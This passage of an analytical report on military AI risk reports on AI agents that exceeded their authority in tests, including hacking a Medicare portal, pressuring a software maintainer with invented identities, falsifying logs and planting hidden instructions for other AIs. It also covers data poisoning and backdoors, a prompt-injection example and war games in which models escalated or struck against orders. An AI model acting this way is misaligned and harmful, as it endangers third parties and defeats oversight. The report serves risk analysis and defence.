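Two weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

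AISI had given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to measure the most the models could do. The agents could therefore reach real people without breaking out of a sealed environment, but they had no authority to contact them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
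| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 exceeded its authority in 21% of its runs, but other users should not expect the same rate. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The other five models never exceeded their authority, but by a common rule of thumb, 44 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

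AISI's findings help distinguish badly specified tasks from models that go too far. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the exercise within its limits. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed and still behaved the same way. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

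AISI is still unsure to what extent the agents treated the people they contacted as part of a fictional exercise. This matters to armed forces because they train on simulated networks that resemble real ones. An agent that mistakes a real network for an exercise could do damage it would otherwise avoid.

The institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert on 28 July, although the activity had begun on 25 July. It is adding real-time monitoring, tighter limits on internet access and checks that each task is solvable. It also plans an outside review by METR.

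### The Australian Medicare portal

In the third case, OpenAI had asked the agent, as part of an internal test, to research public spending on medical care. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal does not hold individuals' data.

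OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August while reviewing past tests and training runs. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

| Case | Unauthorised activity began | Operator recognised it | Delay |
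|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face servers | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| AISI tests | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI about the delay. He also wants investigators to find out why the government's own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents.

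The Australian government set up a taskforce, which is considering whether the breach was a crime. Ministers are also considering whether to make reporting AI-related cyber incidents mandatory, and they plan AI safety legislation for 2027.

### What these cases mean for armed forces

The agents in all three cases ran on general-purpose models in tests, mostly with weaker safeguards than customers get. None of the cases involved a military system in service. They show that capable models can exceed their authority without an attacker and without anyone asking them to, but not how often this would happen in a defence system with different instructions, permissions and monitoring.

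Lebanon24 reported that one laboratory found six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an armed force running 10,000 agent tasks a day would have an incident every two or three days. This estimate is crude because tests differ from real operations and the laboratory may have missed some incidents.

The cases are still relevant because armed forces buy general-purpose models from the same companies, and the US Army already runs agents on its networks. No armed force appears to have reported a comparable incident, but a force would probably classify one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has happened.

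#### Reasons to expect more risk in war

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest three ways in which smaller wars could make loss of control over AI more likely. Time pressure could lead armed forces to deploy systems before they are safe. Staff shortages could lead them to give AI wider permissions. Conflict could also make failures harder to notice and contain. They call this the most speculative part of their argument, and all three effects depend on the warring parties having highly capable AI.

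The summer's incidents make the concern about detection more credible. OpenAI and AISI had good network connections, expert staff and no enemy, and they still took days or weeks to notice the incidents. A headquarters under jamming may be unable to stop an agent running on a ship or at a forward base, and the agent can't ask for clarification. A rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit depends on somebody being able to reach the system.

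It is harder to detect when an agent exceeds its authority in a military cyber unit. When a research agent hacks a website, the hacking itself shows that something has gone wrong. But Army Cyber Command attacks networks as part of its job, so an agent working on an attack might exceed its authority only in its choice of target. A monitor that only looks for hacking couldn't distinguish this from a permitted attack. It would also need an accurate list of permitted networks, which may change every day in a war.

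Secrecy removes another check, disclosure by the agent's operator. Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI told it. If a military agent strayed into a hospital network in a neutral country, its operators might have strong reasons to stay silent, especially if the attack was covert. Rival states have even less practice in admitting such mistakes to each other, and the United States and China agreed only in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

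#### Reasons to expect less

Many military networks have no connection to the internet, so an agent that exceeds its authority on one can reach fewer outsiders. This protection depends on the isolation holding, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet too. A classified network also holds the data that an armed force least wants an agent to copy or delete.

Narrow tasks are probably a better safeguard than isolation. Software that only draws boxes around vehicles in an image can make bad mistakes, but it cannot log into another computer. An agent can be nearly as limited if its operators give it a short task, a few tools and an acceptable way to report failure. The agents stuck on impossible tasks in OpenAI's test had no such way to report failure. Requiring a person to approve each consequential step also helps, unless the person starts approving steps without reviewing them.

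The risk of overreach is low, in peace or war, for most of the image-recognition software that armed forces now use. War would probably increase the risk for general-purpose agents with broad access to operational networks. This is an inference from peacetime tests, and nobody has published wartime data.

### Poisoned data and hostile instructions

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a system learns from. An attacker might add false examples, change labels or tamper with a dataset after its owners have checked it. If someone relabels enough images of one type of rocket launcher as lorries, a model trained on them will learn to ignore that launcher.

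Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to find it. A drone could recognise vehicles correctly in 3,000 trials and still ignore any vehicle with a certain pattern on its roof, if none of the test vehicles had the pattern.

Attackers may need little material to corrupt a language model. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to install a simple backdoor, which made models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for the smallest model and for one trained on more than 20 times as much data, which undermines the assumption that a larger dataset dilutes an attack. The backdoor was harmless, and one more useful to an attacker might be harder to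 install.

Camouflage can also poison training data. A decoy tank that fools a drone causes one error, but if the image enters a training database labelled "tank", it can cause errors in every model that learns from it. Partners who share data also share this risk. Russian forces know that Ukrainian cameras are filming them, so a decoy meant for Ukraine could also mislead British models trained on the footage. Among the AUKUS partners, such a deception could spread as fast as an operator's mistake.

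Partners can look for poisoning by training one model with data from a suspect source and another without it, then comparing them on images they trust. The comparison would reveal a large change in accuracy, but not a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the trusted images.

Prompt injection attacks a model after training, through hostile instructions hidden in the content it processes. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it does not reliably keep them apart. Suppose an AI agent summarises captured documents for an intelligence unit, and one document contains a sentence telling any AI reader to leave out a particular brigade. A human analyst would find that sentence odd and probably report it, but the agent might follow it and produce a summary with no sign of the omission.

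An agent that can send messages or change files can do more damage than one that can only write summaries, though a summary can still mislead its reader. Operators can reduce the danger by separating reading from acting, so that the agent that reads outside material can't act on it. The attacker can also be an AI agent. In AISI's tests, one tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might pick them up.

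### The Five Eyes guidance

In June 2026 officials from all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that advanced AI would greatly strengthen hacking and called for urgent action, according to Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026). Their cyber agencies had already issued three joint sets of guidance on keeping AI systems secure.

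*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, is for organisations that run AI built by somebody else, as most armed forces do. NSA led the work and wrote it for defence companies and the owners of national security systems. The agencies ask operators to check that nobody has altered a model before they use it, restrict who can access it, record its inputs and outputs, and repeat the full evaluation before putting a new version into service. The guidance mostly concerns attackers who tamper with a system or steal it, and offers less help with a model that misbehaves by itself.

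*AI Data Security* followed in May 2025, from the American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies. It covers poisoning, untrustworthy data suppliers, and data that drifts away from real conditions over time. It advises operators to use reliable sources, record where each dataset came from, and use digital signatures to detect changes. A signature proves who supplied a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. For example, a signed Ukrainian image may show a Russian decoy rather than real equipment.

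On 30 April, the NSA (2026) announced the newest guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026). In it, agencies from all five countries recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, the agent's own behaviour, interactions between connected parts, and unclear accountability.

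The agencies advise operators to keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each one to an authorised role and refuse access to any agent not on the list, TechInformed reports. This would limit both agents that exceed their role and attackers who impersonate agents. *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, by TinyFish, a company that builds AI agents, highlights advice to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. The agencies wrote this before the incidents of June and July, which support it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has also published guidance on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

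Army Cyber Command's plan for a team of agents to defend military networks conflicts with this advice, because that is not a low-risk, non-sensitive task. GCHQ also wants agents to defend British infrastructure, though its own National Cyber Security Centre helped write the guidance. The plans could still be compatible with the advice if the agencies expect agents to become more dependable in the next few years. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes the agent guidance as urging step-by-step deployment under human oversight, which would allow wider use as agents improve.

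Defence bodies do not have to follow any of the three documents. The agencies only make recommendations, and NSA classes the guidance on agents as an information sheet. The October guide to control incidents, which sets out ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting them, is also voluntary.

Binding rules would have to come from elsewhere. Since 2022, the NSA has had the power to issue mandatory directives for US national security systems. The US defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security. Any defence ministry can also make the advice binding by writing it into its regulations or supplier contracts.

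Allies could also learn of each other's incidents sooner. In October Britain and Canada agreed to share more information on AI security, including through Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. If the shared reports cover mistakes by the two countries' own AI agents, Canada might hear within days about a British agent that exceeded its authority. Australia heard about OpenAI's after 83 days.

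## Escalation, and the channels that rival states have set up to prevent it

Australia could treat the Medicare breach as a company's failure because the agent came from an allied country and OpenAI eventually admitted what had happened. If the Chinese armed forces had been running the agent, Australian officials might have seen the same break-in as espionage or the start of an attack. Rival states share less information and are more suspicious of each other, so an error that would only prompt a complaint from an ally could widen a conflict between them.

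### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Strategists distinguish three types of escalation by what the people behind an action intended.

In deliberate escalation, a government intensifies a conflict on purpose and expects the other side to notice. For example, it might bomb its opponent's capital after weeks of border fighting to force a settlement.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes an action that it does not expect the other to see as escalatory. In October 1950, American-led forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, told President Truman that there was very little chance of China intervening, but China sent in hundreds of thousands of troops.

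Accidental escalation results from an action that nobody with authority intended. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air defence crew expecting a counter-attack mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The shootdown did not widen the conflict, but it might have if the airliner had been American.

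Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. Threats of retaliation can discourage deliberate escalation but cannot prevent a software fault. States can reduce inadvertent escalation by telling each other which actions they would regard as grave. For accidents, they need testing, tight control and a quick way to explain what happened, because a state that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate.

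### Four ways AI may contribute

#### Less time to decide

The time that leaders have to decide is whatever remains of the warning after everyone else has done their work:

time to decide = warning time − (detection + assessment + carrying out the order)

Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, and a state needs three minutes to detect them, eight to assess the threat and five to carry out an order. That leaves its leaders 14 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to two minutes, they have 20. But if the enemy also uses AI to plan routes that avoid radar, and this cuts the warning to 15 minutes, they have five. So whether AI gives leaders more or less time to decide depends on which side improves faster.

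Leaders can also put themselves under pressure to act quickly. A state that thinks an enemy's software can find its missile launchers within minutes has a reason to fire them early. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before their adversaries. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) American doctrine has a similar aim, so each side gives the other a reason to act faster.

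#### Automated systems reacting to each other

Two states might patrol the same strait with drones, each using software programmed to send 25% more drones than the other side has in the air. If the first state sends 20, the tenth reply is about 186 drones (20 × 1.25^10). Officers who approve one reply a day have ten days to notice the escalation, but if the software replies within a minute, they have at most ten minutes. Testing either system alone would not reveal the problem.

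Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9%, partly because trading programs were reacting to each other's sales. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, and an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped by giving buyers time to return. Nobody can impose such a pause on two navies, as an exchange can on its traders. In a war game that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, although a single game shows only that this can happen.

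#### Accidents read as attacks

An AI agent that exceeds its authority can look like a hostile agent that is following orders. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. An investigator who found falsified logs in a power company's network would reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service. The more a state is known to use agents for spying, the harder it will be for that state to convince anyone that one of them exceeded its authority.

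#### Advice that favours force

Software can also influence a crisis by suggesting what to do. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer at US European Command who gives a language model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The commander would still choose, but if four of the five options involve moving forces forward, the list has already narrowed the choice, and automation bias may narrow it further.

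### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the Soviet and American governments expected the worst of each other.

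Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. In later interviews he explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had fooled the satellites.

Petrov's judgement mattered because it gave slower evidence time to arrive. Warheads would have appeared on Soviet radar several minutes after the satellites saw the launch, and none did. An automatic rule that required satellites and radar to agree would also have rejected the alarm, so the delay and the second sensor mattered at least as much as he did. But the computers could not have worked out from any sensor that an attack with only five missiles made no sense.

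The evidence does not establish that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often say he did. He had no power to order a launch, and the generals and political leaders above him might have doubted the alarm too. The story also depends heavily on what he and a retired general said after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The base-rate formula for alerts shows why the same false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose satellites detect 95% of real attacks and raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the duty officer puts the chance of an attack on any given night at one in a million, an alarm is only about 0.1% likely to be real. If a crisis raises his estimate to one in 1,000, the same alarm appears 49% likely to be real.

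### Language models in war games

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment on escalation by language models in 2024. In each game, one language model played all eight fictional countries in a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to launching a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 games in total. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a step such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike.

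All five models escalated early in the games, and none de-escalated over the 14 days. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose serious violence or nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was the only one of the five not trained on human ratings of its answers, a step that usually makes a model more cautious. Developers have since replaced all five, so the experiment is weak evidence about current models.

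The tendency to escalate also varies with the model and the country it is playing. Elbaum and Panter describe a study in which Benjamin Jensen and colleagues put 400 geopolitical scenarios to seven models and collected 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose to escalate far more often than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, so two allied headquarters could conceivably get different advice from the same model on the same facts.

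#### The comparison with human experts

It is hard to judge whether a model is too aggressive without comparing it with people. In a 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked versions of GPT to produce the teams' decisions. The models agreed with the experts quite often at a high level, but they differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions about strategy.

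The simulated team members agreed with one another far too readily in their discussions, and describing every player as a pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. Real teams argue, which is one way to raise objections to a bad idea before anyone acts on it. A staff that replaced its planning meeting with a simulated one would lose some of that benefit.

#### Testing simple instructions

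Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less warlike. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training that they expected to escalate quickly. In some games they lowered its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word. In others they added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words. They ran ten games for each change.

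| Change | Average escalation score | Difference from default |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

The summary of research barely helped. Telling the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation helped most, and it cut nuclear actions to zero, from 0.08 per country per game with the default settings (about six over the ten games). That is encouraging, but ten games without a nuclear action are compatible with a true rate of up to about one game in four.

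The temperature result needs some care. If one option is *r* times as likely as another at temperature 1, the ratio at temperature *T* is roughly:

*r*^(1/*T*)

In a game with 112 turns (eight countries for 14 days), an option with a 1% chance per turn has about a 68% chance of coming up at least once. Lowering the temperature makes such options rarer. Compared with an option that has a 50% chance, the 1% option is 50 times less likely at a temperature of 1 and 2,500 times less likely at 0.5, and at 0.01 the model practically never chooses it. But lowering the temperature doesn't change which option is most likely, so a model that preferred a strike would recommend it more reliably.

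Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since officials will use them anyway and simple measures work. Their evidence is narrower than this conclusion, because they tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored well. They also gave every country in the game the same calming instruction, whereas a real headquarters cannot write its enemy's prompts.

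#### Payne's nuclear crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, published a simulation with much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. In each turn a model wrote out its reasoning, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

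At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war was rare. No model ever conceded or withdrew, though all sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a fixed end and lost them, but in games with a deadline it escalated sharply as the end approached and won most of them. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Armed forces should therefore use realistic deadlines when they test any model that advises on crises.

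### What simulated play shows about real advice

In Rivera's and Payne's games, models made decisions for whole countries, and no human had to approve their use of weapons. No government is known to use a language model this way. In practice, a model would advise a staff officer, who would pass a shorter list of options to a commander. The commander would probably discuss it with others. Each of these people can reject a reckless suggestion if they have time.

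The games may also make force look normal by listing a nuclear strike as an option, and a model may treat the exercise as a story, in which a crisis that ends quietly is dull. Human players also know that nobody will die, but research published by Reid Pauly in 2018 found that American officials who played war games during the Cold War were often very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. So the artificial setting does not fully explain why models escalate.

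Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025 and found that some carried out nuclear strikes against their supervisors' orders, and that better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour. These tests were also simulations, but they undermine the hope that the problem is limited to old or simple models.

The experiments provide better evidence that AI advice is unstable than they do for any claim about how warlike AI is. A different model, an assigned nationality, a deadline or a few dozen words in the prompt can change the advice substantially. A commander would soon stop trusting a human adviser whose recommendations became half as aggressive after a one-sentence reminder. The commander would at least know about that reminder, but might not know what is in a software prompt that a contractor may have written months earlier.

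A more useful experiment would leave the decision to people. Researchers could give experienced officers the same crisis, show some of them a model's options, and secretly vary how forceful those options were. If the officers' choices followed the model's options, the danger would be real even when a person makes the decision. Lamparth's experts could have been good subjects, but his study compared people with models without measuring how models influence people's decisions.

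### How better information can slow a crisis

Some escalation happens because leaders know too little. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Spy satellite images showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, which removed one argument for a hurried build-up. AI could similarly compare thousands of images in hours and show that the other side's bombers are still parked and its troops have not drawn ammunition. Leaders with good evidence that no attack is coming can wait instead of escalating.

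Better software might also have helped Petrov. Engineers could train a classifier on images of sunlit clouds, and a fusion system could automatically check satellite data against radar. In the time formula, a shorter assessment leaves more time to think. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a related argument for contact between rivals, saying that the US-China dialogue on AI was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

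Whether information calms a crisis depends on what else it makes possible. Images of an enemy's parked bombers reassure the side that holds the images. A system that tracks all of an enemy's mobile missile launchers in real time also allows a surprise attack on them, and the enemy may respond by dispersing the launchers or keeping them ready to fire. The same software could identify the bombers and track the launchers. Evidence that an enemy is standing down is therefore most calming when both sides have it, which is an argument for sharing some of it.

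Leaders would also have to use the minutes saved to think, which didn't happen in the opening assault on Iran. The optimistic case is strongest for warning and monitoring, where a false alarm is the main danger, and weakest for software that finds targets.

### AI and nuclear decisions

Officials from the United States and China met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first dedicated talks on AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration held no second round.

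Still, a more specific result followed the talks. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. It is a political statement that defines no terms and provides no way to check compliance.

The Lima wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In 1983 people controlled the decision throughout, and the danger came from a warning system. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review had gone further by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. The decision is becoming harder to separate from the information behind it. The Pentagon plans to connect its sensors and commanders in one network and use AI to interpret the data,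 and according to Fujimoto and Benz, the plan includes linking in nuclear command and control.

They also explain why a pledge of this kind is hard to verify. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. No instrument can show an inspector what part a model plays in a chain of command, and no state would let a rival examine its nuclear software.

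In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over these systems and to say so in their published doctrines. The resolution is not binding. Most nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained, and most of the countries that voted for it have no nuclear weapons.

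### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China and the United States resumed their AI talks in September 2026, this time as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. The governments agreed to set up the incident channel at Trump and Xi's summit in Washington on 25 September.

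The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications. A US-China defence working group then met on 2 and 3 November.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plans in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but he did not explain what counted as serious. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff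 the channel or what would happen after an alert.

#### The promise in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the announcement a new move from a president who had opposed regulation.

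Bessent described the military promise to the broadcaster CNBC in two ways. He first said it required human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times quotes him. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a swarm of drones to choose every target in an invasion as long as a general had ordered the invasion. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so nobody can check which version the presidents meant. The Lima understanding is narrower but firmer, because both governments wrote it down.

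The presidents of the United States, China and Russia also promised in Shenzhen to talk about reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no deadline or format, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*.

#### The November round

The White House said in September that the US-China dialogue on AI would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). United Daily News later reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described the round as forthcoming and argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether they met on the 27th.

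By early December neither government appeared to have published a list of incidents that would trigger an alert, or named the office that would send or receive one. They may have agreed on some of this privately. Keeping contact points private would be normal for a sensitive channel, but keeping the triggers private makes less sense, because companies and military units need to know what to report.

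Washington and Moscow have been more exact about nuclear accidents. A 1971 agreement required each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or if its warning systems detected unidentified objects. Since the late 1980s each has also run a risk reduction centre staffed around the clock. The two countries wrote those rules after the Cuban missile crisis, and the first serious AI incident between Washington and Beijing may likewise come before there are comparable rules for AI.

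### An AI agent disables a hospital network

Suppose an American cyber unit sets an AI agent to map the network of a Chinese naval base. A maintenance contractor serves both the base and a city hospital. Although nobody in Washington ordered it to, the agent follows the contractor's login into the hospital's network, tries to cover its tracks and locks the staff out of the patient records. Surgeons postpone operations and ambulances drive to other hospitals.

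| Step | Who must act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The unit's monitoring staff | Their list of permitted networks is out of date |
| Report | The unit's commander | The operation is so secret that few officials may hear of it |
| Decide | Senior officials in Washington | Admitting the mistake would reveal the spying on the naval base |
| Call | Whoever staffs the channel | No agreed threshold says that a hospital counts |
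| Answer | A Chinese official who can reach the leadership | The message does not reach the people planning a response |

If each of the five steps works nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, the whole chain works about 59% of the time (0.9^5). The steps also take time. OpenAI and AISI needed between three days and several weeks to recognise what their agents had done, and Chinese investigators might trace the attack to American servers sooner. China's leaders would then have to decide how to respond without knowing that the attack was an accident.

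The decision in Washington is probably the step most likely to fail. Warning Beijing would bring certain embarrassment, while retaliation might never come, so officials would be tempted to wait. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. If the agreed message had to say only that the attack was unintended, that the agent had stopped and how to remove its code, Washington could warn Beijing without describing the operation.

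An agent that belonged to a company would add another step. Triolo says both governments first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents to them. Without such rules, the first American official to hear about the hospital might be the one who receives China's complaint.

The two sides would also need to decide which incidents warrant an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident that affects nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. Triolo's suggested trigger, an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country, would catch problems earlier but could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them carefully.

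Communication between states can fail because a warning does not reach the right people or because one side refuses to talk. In January 1995 Russian radar crews took a research rocket launched by Norwegian and American scientists for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and China declined.

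The two governments could make the chain less fragile by letting the victim start it. China could use the channel to ask whether the agent was American, which would be easier than Washington confessing. Both sides could agree in advance to answer such questions within a few hours. Washington might lie, since a state that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident, but it could support its answer by helping to restore the records. A similar arrangement already exists on paper. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their countries would respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests.

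Bessent and He Lifeng run the AI dialogue, and their ministries handle trade and finance. An accident involving a military agent would fall to defence officials, who are working separately on crisis communications, a subject that REAIM's 2026 text also addresses. Someone would have to put the two groups in touch before the first emergency. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and practice on the line itself is an easy way to start one. Operators in Washington and Moscow have tested their hotline every hour for decades, for much of that time by sending each other passages of literature.

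## Dependence on foreign governments and private suppliers

The United States and China set up their incident channel because each fears what the other's software may do. Allies face a different risk because they depend on each other's software and on the companies that make it.

### How a force can lose a system it relies on

A foreign government or company can deliberately cut off a service. In March 2025, after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. The satellite firm Maxar confirmed that the US government had also suspended Ukrainian accounts on its imagery service. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone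 calls.

A supplier's service can fail without anyone deciding to cut it off. On 24 July 2025 a software failure took the Starlink satellite network offline for about two and a half hours, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces said the network was down along the whole front. A supplier can also change a system without stopping it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. Military staff who had tested the earlier version would have been relying on outdated test results, perhaps without knowing it.

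A lack of access for testing is harder to notice because the system keeps working. A buyer who reaches a model only through the supplier's cloud can send it questions and score the answers, but can't examine the model itself or go back to last month's version to see what changed.

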